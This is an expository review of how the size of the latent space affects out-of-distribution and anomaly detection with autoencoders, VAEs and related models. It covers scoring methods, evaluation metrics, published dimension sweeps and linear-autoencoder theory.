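# How the size of the latent space affects out-of-distribution detection with generative models and autoencoders

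## How do these models detect unfamiliar inputs, and what is the latent dimension?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. It is needed because most models produce an answer for any input. For example, a classifier of food photographs will label a selfie as some dish unless a separate check rejects it first. The check gives each input a numerical score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. Autoencoders and related generative models can supply this score without labels, since they learn only to reproduce their training data or to estimate how probable an input is. They pass each input through a short list of numbers called the latent code. The length of this list is the latent dimension, d, which the designer chooses before training.

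### OOD inputs and anomalies

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which a new input can differ from the training data. It can belong to a category that the training data lack (semantic shift), or it can belong to a familiar category but look different, as when a sketch replaces a photograph (covariate shift). A common test of semantic shift is to train a model on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and then give it handwritten digits from MNIST.

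Anomaly detection defines what is normal and looks for departures from it. For example, a hospital might train a model on brain scans of healthy people and then test it on a scan with a lesion. The lesion fills only a small part of the image, so averaging the score over the whole image can hide it.

Anomaly detection and OOD detection overlap so much that the name a study uses is a poor guide to what the experimenter did. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) notes that some studies use the terms interchangeably and others keep them apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives one proposed distinction, which is that anomaly detection trains on normal samples without labels, while OOD detection trains on labelled categories. This distinction means little for the models discussed here, which need no labels for either task. The experimenter trains them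 on normal (in-distribution) inputs alone and then scores a mixture of normal and unfamiliar ones.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) proved in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that, under a mild condition, any score has some OOD sources on which it does no better than random guessing. A score reduces thousands of pixel values to one number, so a very different source of images can produce the same distribution of scores. A finding about latent dimension for some unfamiliar inputs may therefore not hold for others.

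### How an autoencoder and a VAE encode and decode

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. Take a greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is a list x of 4,096 numbers. The encoder f turns it into a code z = f(x) of d numbers, perhaps 32. The decoder g receives nothing but the code and turns it back into 4,096 numbers, the reconstruction x̂ = g(z). Training adjusts both networks to make the reconstruction loss small over the N training images:

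L = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

Each term in the sum is the squared difference between an image and its reconstruction, added up over all pixels. With only 32 numbers to represent 4,096, the networks cannot preserve every possible image, so minimizing the loss leads them to preserve whatever varies most among the training images.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes the standard form, in which the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent dimension. The model then samples a code z = μ + σε, where ε is standard normal noise, and the decoder turns z into a distribution over images. The model also has a prior, a fixed distribution over codes that does not depend on the input and is usually a standard normal in each dimension.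 The prior and decoder together determine the likelihood p(x), which is how probable an image x is under the model, averaged over codes drawn from the prior.

With a neural network as decoder, that average is generally too hard to compute exactly. Training instead maximises a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO(x) = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes z for the input x, p(z) is the prior, and E averages over codes drawn from q. The reconstruction term, E[log p(x | z)], is high when the decoder can reproduce x from the sampled codes. If the decoder's output is Gaussian with variance τ², this term equals the average squared error divided by −2τ², plus a constant, as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows. That squared error is the autoencoder's loss, except that the codes are sampled.

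The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the input's code distribution lies from the prior. For one latent dimension it comes to

½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1)

A latent dimension's KL term is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every input, and the dimension then carries no information. With μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the KL term is about 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). Using a dimension in a VAE therefore raises the ELBO only if reconstruction improves by more than the KL term it adds. A plain autoencoder has no such penalty. Hierarchical VAEs, which stack several layers of latent variables from fine detail to general structure, sum the KL terms over their layers.

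Kingma and Welling show that the log-likelihood, log p(x), exceeds the ELBO by exactly the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of codes given x. This gap can differ between inputs, so ranking inputs by ELBO may give a different order than ranking them by likelihood.

### Three families of score

The oldest idea is to use the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², as the score. This assumes that a network trained only on normal inputs will reconstruct others poorly. In the hospital example, a decoder trained only on healthy tissue would ideally reconstruct healthy tissue where the lesion is, so the error would be large in that patch. The assumption can fail because an autoencoder may learn to compress images in general and copy unfamiliar inputs just as faithfully.

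Another family ignores the decoder after training and looks at where the code lands. Ascarate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *VAE with Hyperspherical Coordinates*, encode all the training images, encode the test image, and take the mean distance from the test code to its k nearest training codes:

A(z) = (1/k) Σ distance(z, zᵢ)

They use k = 3. A related approach fits a probability density to the training codes and flags test codes where the density is low. Both depend on the encoder placing unfamiliar inputs away from normal ones, but the reconstruction loss doesn't require this.

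The remaining family of methods scores an input by its likelihood, or by the ELBO as a substitute, and flags inputs with low scores. A VAE's ELBO combines a reconstruction term with a KL term, so an input can score low because the decoder reconstructs it badly or because its code distribution lies far from the prior. Likelihood seems the most principled score, though generative models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to OOD images than to normal ones.

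The latent dimension, d, affects each family of methods differently. For reconstruction error, d limits how much of the input the decoder can reproduce. Distance scores measure distance in a d-dimensional space, and distances behave differently in three dimensions than in three hundred. For the ELBO, d sets the maximum number of latent dimensions the model can use, and training determines how many it uses.

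### Four measures of size

A set of 64 by 64 images might show a grey disc on a black background, with only the disc's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness varying between images. Each image would have 4,096 pixel values, but three numbers would describe it completely. The "size" of a code for these images could mean at least four different quantities, and their values may differ.

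The **latent dimension** is the number of values in the code. The designer sets it, and it is a property of the network alone. For the disc images, it could be 3, 32 or 128.

The **intrinsic dimension** of a data set is the number of independent directions in which the data vary locally. For the disc images, it is three. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) contrasts it with the ambient dimension, which for these images is the number of pixels, 4,096. The survey includes a similar real data set of 698 images of a sculpted face, also 64 by 64 pixels, in which two camera angles and the direction of the light vary. Its intrinsic dimension is widely believed to be three, but estimates from eight methods range from 3.5 to 25.7.

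No one knows the true intrinsic dimension of ordinary photographs. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values in that study. Each range comes from varying the number of neighbours used. As a check, the study applied the same method to artificial dog pictures generated from ten freely varying numbers, and the estimates settled near ten.

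The intrinsic dimension is only a rough guide to choosing d, because an autoencoder may need fewer or more code values than that. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) cites an autoencoder that reconstructed MNIST accurately from five numbers, fewer than the estimates above, though what counts as accurate depends partly on how much error is tolerated. Other data need more code values than they have degrees of freedom. A shape that rotates through a full circle has one degree of freedom, its angle, but needs two code values, because any continuous encoder that maps the circle to a line gives two different angles the same code.

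**Active dimensions** are the latent dimensions that carry information about the input after training. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, introduced the usual test, which counts a dimension as active if its mean μ has a variance above 0.01 across the data. Their VAE with 50 latent dimensions had 19 active ones on MNIST. Deleting the inactive dimensions changed the test log-likelihood by less than 0.06 nats, which suggests that the test identifies the right ones. The count also depends on the training objective. When they trained the same architecture on MNIST with a tighter bound than the ELBO, it had up to 25 active dimensions.

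Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026), in *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, show more clearly that a model may not use all the latent dimensions it is given. On MNIST, a VAE with ten latent dimensions used all ten, while one with 128 used about eleven. Dimensions called "inactive" can still carry information, however. After correcting for the tiny scale of these dimensions, Clapham et al. could recover some properties of the image from them, including its class. The variance test misses this information because it measures only how much a dimension varies.

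Active and intrinsic dimension can also differ. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes images of a blob that varies only in horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions. A β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a factor β and so penalizes each active dimension more heavily, used two.

**Information transmitted** is the mutual information between input and code: how much knowing the code reduces uncertainty about the input, in bits or nats. It depends on noise as well as on the number of dimensions. For a VAE dimension with constant noise σ, Clapham and colleagues give an upper limit of

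½ log(1 + Var(μ)/σ²)

and the dimension reaches this limit when the means follow a normal distribution. Suppose the means have variance 1. With σ = 0.1 the limit is 3.3 bits, enough to tell about ten positions of the disc apart. With σ = 0.01 it is 6.6 bits, or about a hundred positions. Three latent dimensions could thus carry up to 10 bits or up to 20 with no change in d. A plain autoencoder adds no noise, so even a single number could in theory carry unlimited information, and only the smoothness of the networks and the precision of the arithmetic hold it back.

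A bottleneck is any restriction on what passes from encoder to decoder, so it need not come from a small latent dimension. Raising d from 32 to 128 for the disc images leaves their intrinsic dimension at three. In a VAE, it may also barely change the number of active dimensions or the number of bits that reach the decoder. A plain autoencoder has no KL term to discourage use of the extra dimensions, so the same change can let through more information about inputs that look nothing like a disc.

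### AUROC and FPR95

Most studies summarise a detector's performance with one or both of two numbers. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, where a high score means "unfamiliar". Suppose a detector gives five normal images the scores 2, 3, 4, 5 and 8, and four OOD images the scores 6, 7, 9 and 10. The OOD image scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs (all except 6 against 8 and 7 against 8), so the AUROC is 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a lower value means the detector tends to score normal inputs higher than OOD ones.

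FPR95 is the false-positive rate at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. It describes performance at a single threshold, whereas AUROC averages over all thresholds. In this small sample, detecting 95% of the OOD images means detecting all four, so the threshold must be just below 6. One of the five normal images, with a score of 8, is then wrongly flagged as OOD, so FPR95 is 20%.

That calculation counts OOD inputs as the positives, as Zhang and colleagues do. Yang and colleagues count normal inputs as the positives. Under their convention, the threshold must accept 95% of normal images, which here means all five, and the false positives are the OOD images it also accepts. It accepts two of the four OOD images, the 6 and the 7, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 50%.

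One measure can also change while the other stays the same. If the OOD scores are instead 4.5, 9, 10 and 11, the AUROC is still 0.90, because the OOD image again scores higher in 18 pairs. With OOD inputs as positives, FPR95 doubles to 40%, because the threshold must drop to 4.5 to include the lowest-scoring OOD image. With normal inputs as positives, it falls to 25%. A change in latent dimension that improves one measure may therefore leave another unchanged or make it worse.

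### Three patterns to explain

Plots of detection quality against the latent dimension d take three broad shapes. In some, detection improves as d increases from a very small value and then levels off, so a larger latent space than necessary uses more computation but loses little accuracy. In others, detection peaks and then declines, so a space that is too large can hurt detection as much as one that is too small. In the rest, d has little effect across the whole range, so a designer could choose almost any value.

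## Where does the finding of diminishing returns come from?

The claim that a larger latent space improves detection up to a point usually comes from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a method called Deep SAD. In an experiment that varied the method's latent dimension d from 16 to 512, detection improved and then levelled off as d increased. However, Deep SAD is not a generative model, and it learns partly from labelled anomalies. The evidence that generative models follow the same curve is weaker.

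### How Deep SAD works

The method trains an ordinary autoencoder, then discards the decoder and keeps the encoder φ. It fixes the centre c at the average code of the training images, excluding any labelled anomalies.

In the next stage, the encoder learns to place normal images close to c. With n unlabelled images xᵢ and m labelled anomalies aⱼ, the loss is

L = (1/(n + m)) [ Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖² + η Σ 1/‖φ(aⱼ) − c‖² ]

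plus a small penalty on large network weights. The constant η sets the importance of the labelled anomalies, and the main experiments use η = 1. The sum over unlabelled images pulls all of them towards the centre, on the assumption that most are normal. The sum over labelled anomalies pushes those away: an anomaly at distance 0.5 from c adds 4 to its sum, while one at distance 2 adds only 0.25. Placing every image at c would make the pull term zero but the push term enormous, so the labelled anomalies also prevent that trivial solution.

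After training, the score of a new image is its distance from the centre, ‖φ(x) − c‖. The latent dimension limits what the autoencoder can preserve during pre-training, and it also sets how many directions the encoder can later use to separate anomalies from normal images.

### The sweep from 16 to 512 dimensions

Ruff and colleagues tried d = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which each have ten classes. In each experiment one class was normal, for example the digit 3, and the other nine were anomalies. Labelled anomalies from one of those nine classes made up 5% of the training set. They also polluted the unlabelled data, so that 10% of it was anomalies from all nine classes. Ten choices of normal class and nine choices of labelled class gave 90 experiments per setting.

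They report that "detection performance increases with dimension d, converging to an upper bound". They published the sweep as a graph without a table, but AUROCs from another experiment in the same paper roughly indicate the level of performance. That experiment used the same labelling and pollution at the method's default sizes. The comparison method, hybrid SSAD, applies an older, non-neural detector that also uses labelled anomalies to the codes of an autoencoder.

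| Data set | Default d | Deep SAD | Hybrid SSAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 | 0.912 ± 0.049 | 0.860 ± 0.046 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 | 0.782 ± 0.091 | 0.798 ± 0.090 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 0.718 ± 0.070 | 0.693 ± 0.085 |

Deep SAD was ahead on two data sets and slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST, although the experimenters gave hybrid SSAD an advantage by tuning its settings on a tenth of the test set. The ± values are standard deviations over the 90 experiments, which use different classes, so much of the spread may come from some classes being harder than others. The spread does not measure how much the result would change if the same experiment were repeated.

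Part of the levelling-off may also come from the design of the networks. In the default design for Fashion-MNIST, a layer of 64 units comes just before the code. If the sweep changed only the size of the code, a code of 512 numbers would be computed from 64 numbers and could vary in at most 64 independent directions. On MNIST the same limit would be 196, because the layers before the code output four feature maps of at most 7 by 7 values. CIFAR-10 is the better test, because up to 2,048 values reach its final layer.

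### Keep the information, then compress

Ruff and colleagues explain the curve through the mutual information between the image and its code. Pre-training should preserve plenty of information about the image, and the next stage should then squeeze the normal codes into a small region. They summarise the two aims as maximising

I(X; Z) + β [H(Z⁻) − H(Z⁺)]

Here I(X; Z) is the mutual information between input X and code Z, and β is a weight. H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, for anomalous codes (Z⁻) and normal codes (Z⁺). If the codes follow a normal distribution with the same variance σ² in every direction, their entropy is

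H(Z) = (d/2)(1 + log 2πσ²)

so for a fixed d, pulling normal codes towards the centre lowers it.

On this reading, d should be large enough for the code to hold sufficient information before compression starts. Suppose the digit 3 is normal and a very small code records only the slant and thickness of the strokes. An 8 with the same slant and thickness would get nearly the same code as a 3, and pulling the 3s closer to the centre would pull that 8 along with them. A larger code could also record whether the loops are closed. Once the code holds the information that separates the classes, more dimensions help little.

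Large codes did no harm, perhaps because Deep SAD pulls normal images towards the centre in every latent dimension, including those that record irrelevant detail. A plain autoencoder scored by reconstruction error does not do this, so extra dimensions might affect it quite differently.

The sweep does not test this account directly, because it measured AUROC and not mutual information. Changing d also altered both stages. The gain could have come from better pre-training, as the authors suggest, or from giving the encoder more directions to push labelled anomalies in. An experiment that pre-trained encoders of different sizes, then compressed all their codes to the same final size, would help to separate these two explanations.

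### How the claim reached OOD detection

Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs*, cite the Deep SAD paper as showing that a larger latent dimension generally improves OOD detection, up to a point of diminishing returns. They conclude that a model can have too little capacity to represent its training data, or so much that it overfits to irrelevant details.

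This restatement changes the original finding in two ways. The Deep SAD experiment tested anomaly detection within a single data set, such as telling a 3 from other digits. It did not test images from a different source, such as digits given to a model trained on images of clothing. The reported results of the original sweep also show an upper bound but no decline, so the warning about overfitting needs separate evidence.

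The training data also make the result harder to transfer to generative models and autoencoders. OOD detection with generative models normally assumes that the model was trained only on normal inputs. In the Deep SAD sweep, the network was trained on labelled examples of one anomalous class and unlabelled examples of all nine, so no class in the test was entirely new to it. The result is good evidence that a small code can limit the performance of this kind of detector, but only indirect evidence about a VAE or an autoencoder that must detect kinds of input absent from its training data.

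### A generative model of particle collisions

Patel and Dorigo (2026), in *Learning the Standard Model Manifold*, ran a comparable sweep on a generative model, using simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The normal inputs were ordinary collisions that produce two jets, or sprays of particles. The anomalies were collisions in which a hypothetical particle, the W′, decays into two jets. Fourteen numbers describe the momentum, mass and internal structure of the two jets in each collision.

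The model has a VAE-like encoder. A diffusion model, which learns to remove noise added to the codes in many small steps, smooths the latent space. A decoder then reconstructs the 14 numbers. The score is the squared reconstruction error divided by the reconstruction's estimated uncertainty, which comes from running the encoder several times with different random noise.

Patel and Dorigo trained the model with d = 4, 8, 16 and 32, using six random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.) At d = 4, detection was worse and varied more between seeds. They judged d = 16 the best balance between capacity and stability. Increasing d to 32 raised the average AUROC only slightly and increased the variation between seeds. They take this as a sign that the model had slightly too much capacity for the amount of training data.

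This looks like the Deep SAD curve, but with much lower performance. At d = 16 the average AUROC was 0.59 ± 0.03, not far above chance, and individual seeds ranged from 0.533 to 0.627. With six independent seeds per size and that much variation, a difference between two averages would have to be roughly 0.04 to be distinguishable from noise. The marginal gain at d = 32 could therefore be due to noise.

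In the sweep, codes of 16 and 32 numbers are longer than the 14 input numbers they encode, so their width alone imposes no bottleneck. Any restriction at those sizes has to come from the noise in the codes and the penalties in the training objective. The small gain in detection from further width is therefore unsurprising.

Those penalties mattered more than the choice between 16 and 32 dimensions. Removing one part of the model at a time at d = 16 gave these results:

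| Model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.59 ± 0.03 |
| Without diffusion | 0.67 ± 0.01 |
| Without the KL term | 0.71 ± 0.02 |
| Without the mass penalty | 0.72 ± 0.01 |

The mass penalty discourages the score from depending on jet mass. Physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in a mass distribution, and a score that follows mass can distort that distribution. Patel and Dorigo therefore prefer the full model despite its lower AUROC. The sweep over d kept all these parts in place, so a less constrained model might gain more, or lose more, from a larger code. Patel and Dorigo describe their chosen design as lying on a wide plateau of stable performance, which seems fair for this model but not necessarily for generative models in general.

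### A method whose curve is mostly flat

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2019) tested a range of code sizes in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Random Distances* and found that larger codes brought little benefit. Their method, Random Distance Prediction, starts with a fixed random function that turns each input into a list of numbers. A neural network learns to produce codes of the same length, so that the similarity between any two codes matches the similarity between the corresponding random lists. For anomaly detection, the network also learns to reproduce the random list. The anomaly score is the squared difference between the network's code and the random list, which should be larger for inputs unlike the training data.

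Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tabular data sets with 10 to 9,467 columns, including records of network attacks and credit card fraud. Detection performance was generally stable across code lengths, but on quite a few data sets it fell as the code grew. They recommend a length of 50 for all 14. At that length, the average AUROC ranged from 0.570 on the hardest data set to 0.997 on the easiest, where a larger code could hardly have improved it.

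They think random distances contain too little information to teach the network richer features, so it has no use for the extra dimensions. This fits the Deep SAD account. A larger code helps only if the training task gives the network something useful to store in it, and reconstructing an image requires more detail than matching random distances. The same study recommends a length of 1,024 when the codes are used to group inputs, on the grounds that grouping needs more information than anomaly detection. But the grouping setup also adds a reconstruction loss, among other differences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

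### Telling a plateau from a decline or from noise

Performance plateaus when its average stays about the same over a wide range of latent sizes, and declines when that average falls by more than the chance variation between training runs. Many published sweeps include too few sizes, or too few runs per size, to distinguish either pattern from noise.

The range of latent sizes tested can determine whether performance appears to flatten or fall. *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes an autoencoder with an extra layer that reduces the encoder's D outputs to d numbers. Performance changed little for d up to 30, then fell as d approached D, noticeably on two text datasets where D was 128. The largest d tested was 50, which is 39% of D for text but only about 4% for images, where D was 1,152. Performance on images stayed flat over this range, but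 it might have fallen at larger sizes.

The plateau seems to hold elsewhere. *A Classifier-Based Approach to Multi-Class Anomaly Detection for Astronomical Transients* (2024) reports that latent sizes above about 50 gave comparable results, with no drop in performance in large latent spaces. Its detector looks for unusual codes inside a classifier of brief events in the sky, such as exploding stars. Like Deep SAD, it is not a generative model.

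*Anomaly detection with spiking neural networks for LHC physics* (2025) instead reports a decline for an autoencoder on LHC data. It compares d = 4, 8 and 12, with five models at each size. As d grew, reconstruction of the training data improved, but detection generally got worse and varied more between models. A version built from spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses, handled larger codes better. Using five models per size makes it less likely that a lucky run explains the result, but three sizes give little information about where a decline begins.

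The same detector can produce different curves for different anomalies. *Anomalies, Representations, and Self-Supervision* (2023) tests several kinds of simulated new physics with codes of up to 400 dimensions. For one kind, detection peaked between 120 and 200 dimensions, while for the others it rose or levelled off up to 400. An average could hide the peak. The experimenters also used the same autoencoder design to score codes of every size, and they note that tuning it separately for each size might improve the results at larger sizes. An apparent peak can therefore result from using a network tuned for smaller codes.

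Tests of other generative models at several latent sizes have found no consistent pattern. *The MVTec 3D-AD Dataset for Unsupervised 3D Anomaly Detection and Localization* (2021) compares sizes of 128, 512 and 2,048 on three-dimensional scans of objects, scoring each model on how well it locates defects (higher is better). One model was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated data from real data. On scans divided into small cubes, the GAN scored 0.536, 0.583 and 0.555, with a slight peak at 512. An autoencoder scored 0.348, 0.269 and 0.305 on the same scans, with a dip at 512. On depth images, neither model's score changed by more than 0.008. The paper reports one average per size and no spread, so the GAN's peak and the autoencoder's dip may both be noise.

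*Rethinking Test-time Likelihood* (2024) covers a far wider range, from 1 to 5,000 dimensions, with a score based on the length of the code vector (its distance from zero):

| d | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 |
| 3,096 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 0.59 |

These numbers neither level off nor decline steadily. The lowest value, 0.22 at d = 100, means that the score separated the two groups fairly well but in the wrong direction. Reversing the score would give 0.78, the best result in the table, but nobody could have known to reverse it without examples of the OOD inputs.

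## Why can a latent space be too small or too large for reconstruction error?

Reconstruction error works as an OOD score when the autoencoder copies normal inputs well and OOD inputs badly. If the latent space is too small, the model underfits and cannot reproduce the regular variation of the normal data. Normal inputs then get large, uneven errors that are hard to tell apart from those of OOD inputs. If the latent space is too large, the spare dimensions can let the network copy features that were absent from its training data, so OOD inputs get small errors too. The best size lies in between and depends on both the normal data and how the OOD inputs differ from it.

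### The trade-off in a linear autoencoder

The simplest autoencoder has one linear layer as its encoder and another as its decoder. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, use a result from 1989 to show that such a network, once fully trained, is equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction in which the training data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The code keeps an input's position along the first d directions. The decoder sets the position along every other direction to the training average, which is zero for centred data. For an input with n coordinates x₁ to xₙ along these directions, the reconstruction error is therefore the sum of the squares that the code leaves out:

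Q = Σ xⱼ², summed over j = d + 1 to n

For example, normal data might be Gaussian with ten directions. Three directions hold the real structure and have variances of 9, 4 and 1. The other seven hold only noise and have a variance of 0.1 each. An OOD input is a normal input plus a fixed shift, whose square is 0.5 in every direction.

The square of a Gaussian coordinate with variance λ has mean λ and variance 2λ². Adding a shift s raises the mean by s². Two quantities then describe how well the score works:

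gap = Σ sⱼ²

noise = √(2 Σ λⱼ²)

Both sums include only the discarded directions. The gap is the average amount by which OOD inputs score higher than normal ones, and the noise is the standard deviation of the score among normal inputs. At d = 1, the gap is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and the noise is √(2 × (16 + 1 + 0.07)), or about 5.8, so the gap is about 0.8 times the noise.

| d | Gap | Noise | Gap/noise, shift in every direction | Gap/noise, shift in last direction only |
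|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 5.84 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 1.46 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.37 | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.5 | 7.1 |

The gap column is for the shift in every direction. From d = 1 to d = 3, the code adds the directions where normal inputs vary a lot, so the noise falls by a factor of almost 16 while the gap shrinks only from 4.5 to 3.5. Beyond d = 3, little noise remains to be removed, but each extra dimension still reduces the gap by 0.5. The AUROC falls from above 0.99 at d = 3 to 0.89 at d = 9. At d = 10 the code holds the entire input, so every error is zero and the score cannot distinguish shifted inputs from normal ones.

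The last column uses a different OOD input, with a squared shift of 1 in the tenth direction and none elsewhere. Its gap is 1 at every size up to d = 9, because the code doesn't include the tenth direction. The noise keeps falling, so the ratio climbs from 2.7 at d = 3 to 7.1 at d = 9. If the shift were only in the first direction, any code with at least one dimension would copy it completely, so the gap would be zero at every size. The same model and normal data can therefore produce a ratio that peaks, rises steadily or stays flat as d grows, depending on which direction the OOD input is shifted in.

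Bouman and Heskes prove a general form of the flat case. A linear autoencoder reconstructs any point in the space spanned by its first d directions with zero error. Because that space extends without limit, an input can be arbitrarily far from all the training data and still score as perfectly normal.

### Sensor faults in a chemical plant

Engineers use the same PCA score to monitor industrial plants, where an unusual residual can reveal a faulty sensor. In *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, Tamura and Tsujita measured how the score's sensitivity depends on d in a simulated chemical plant with 16 sensors. They divided the size of a faulty reading's residual by the threshold for raising an alarm, which gives a ratio similar to the one above.

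The best size depended strongly on the fault. It was 4 for a constant offset in a flow sensor, 12 for a drift in a pressure sensor and 13 for random noise in another pressure sensor. Four common rules for estimating the plant's "true" dimension from normal data alone gave sizes between 2 and 8, far below the most sensitive sizes for the two pressure-sensor faults. The latent space could also be too large. With more than about ten components, the model reproduced nearly all of the flow-sensor fault, so the fault barely affected the residual.

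Tamura and Tsujita therefore pair the residual with a second statistic, which measures how unusual a sample's position in the latent space is. This second statistic is a kind of latent distance, discussed later. The plant monitor in *OperAItor* (2026) uses the same pairing. It keeps 23 components from 42 measurements and controller outputs, and it confirms a fault when either statistic exceeds its threshold three times in a row.

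Large codes caused another problem in the simulated plant. Tamura and Tsujita set each threshold to give 5% false alarms, but several of the larger models gave about 40% on fresh normal data. The residual of a large model has only a few directions, with very little variance, so small errors in estimating that variance matter a lot. Raising the threshold two or three times brought false alarms back below 5%, and the larger models kept their advantage for the faults that suited them. AUROC would not reveal this problem, since it does not depend on a particular threshold.

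### What an ideal code would hold

Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, describe the same trade-off in terms of information. They treat an abnormal scan Xₐ as a healthy scan Xₙ with a lesion added. The ideal autoencoder would output the healthy scan in both cases. Its code Z would then satisfy two conditions:

I(Xₙ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

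I(Xₐ; Z) = H(Xₙ)

I is mutual information and H is entropy. According to the first equation, the code holds all the information in a healthy scan. According to the second, the code of an abnormal scan holds the same amount of information, so it contains nothing about the lesion.

Training on healthy scans rewards the network for meeting the first condition. The loss does not penalise a code that can also represent lesions, because the training scans contain none. Cai and colleagues therefore propose reducing the entropy of the code until it matches that of the healthy scans, and they consider a smaller latent dimension the simplest way to do this. Healthy scans that vary more would need a larger code.

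This explains both failures clearly, but it is an incomplete guide to choosing d. The derivation assumes that an abnormal scan contains all the information in its healthy version. If a lesion hides the tissue behind it, this assumption fails, and no latent code could recover the healthy scan exactly.

Limiting the amount of information in a code also does not determine which information it keeps. In the linear example, the code with d = 3 is close to ideal because it keeps all the real structure and drops the noise. It still copies the part of the OOD shift that lies in its three directions, which is 1.5 out of a total squared shift of 5. Similarly, a code of the ideal size could reproduce a lesion that changes a scan in the same way as healthy scans differ from one another. It might reproduce an enlarged heart, for example, if healthy hearts in the training set also vary in size.

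Finally, d controls entropy only indirectly, since it does not limit how much information each number in a noiseless code can hold.

### Can a narrow code still copy anomalies?

Some earlier work blamed missed anomalies on an "identical shortcut", in which the autoencoder learns to output whatever it receives. Cai and colleagues argue in their Proposition 1 that a small enough code prevents this. Their network has a layer of D values just before the code and another of D values just after it. If the connecting layers are linear, copying those D values perfectly requires

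W₁W₂ = I

where W₁ is a D × d matrix, W₂ is a d × D matrix and I is the D × D identity matrix. This amounts to D² equations with 2Dd unknowns. They conclude that a solution needs at least as many unknowns as equations, so copying is impossible when d is below D/2.

The conclusion is correct, but the boundary is D rather than D/2. The product of a D × d matrix and a d × D matrix has rank at most d, while the identity has rank D, so no linear solution exists for any d below D. For example, there is no solution when D = 4 and d = 3, even though the counting argument would allow one, with 16 equations and 24 unknowns.

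The network that Cai and colleagues trained has non-linear functions between its layers, so their proof describes an idealised version of it, but the rank argument also extends to non-linear networks. Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022), in *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, note that the outputs of an autoencoder with d code values form a set of at most d dimensions. The matrix of its responses to small changes in an input has at most d non-zero eigenvalues. A network that copied every image of 64 by 64 pixels would need 4,096 non-zero eigenvalues, so no network with a shorter code can copy all such images.

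Cai and colleagues set D to 1,024 and found that errors on chest X-rays fell as d grew, then stopped falling above d = 512. They take this as confirmation of Proposition 1. But the rank argument does not explain why errors would stop falling at 512, and other limits of the network could be the cause. Even above 512, abnormal X-rays had larger errors than normal ones, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the network's limited capacity.

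Neither bound explains why one small latent space detects anomalies better than another. Both rule out an autoencoder that copies every possible image perfectly at d = 4 and at d = 128, but the two sizes perform very differently in the experiments below. A detector fails if it copies the anomalies it is given, even if it cannot copy every possible image.

Bouman and Heskes tested this with an autoencoder that had a two-dimensional latent space, a size they chose to rule out the identical shortcut. They trained it on the MNIST digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched the latent space for points that changed little when decoded and re-encoded. One such point decoded to an image that shared features with the training digits but resembled none of them. Its reconstruction error was 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. Similarly, for a network trained on 0 and 1, a blend of the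 two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest error for any training image was 1.61.

Autoencoders seem to reconstruct inputs unlike their training data through two mechanisms. The first involves units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, which many networks use. Far outside the training data, moving further in the same direction switches no more units on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one and can keep copying inputs at any distance. The second occurs between two groups of training data, where the units that reconstruct each group can overlap and reproduce a mixture of both.

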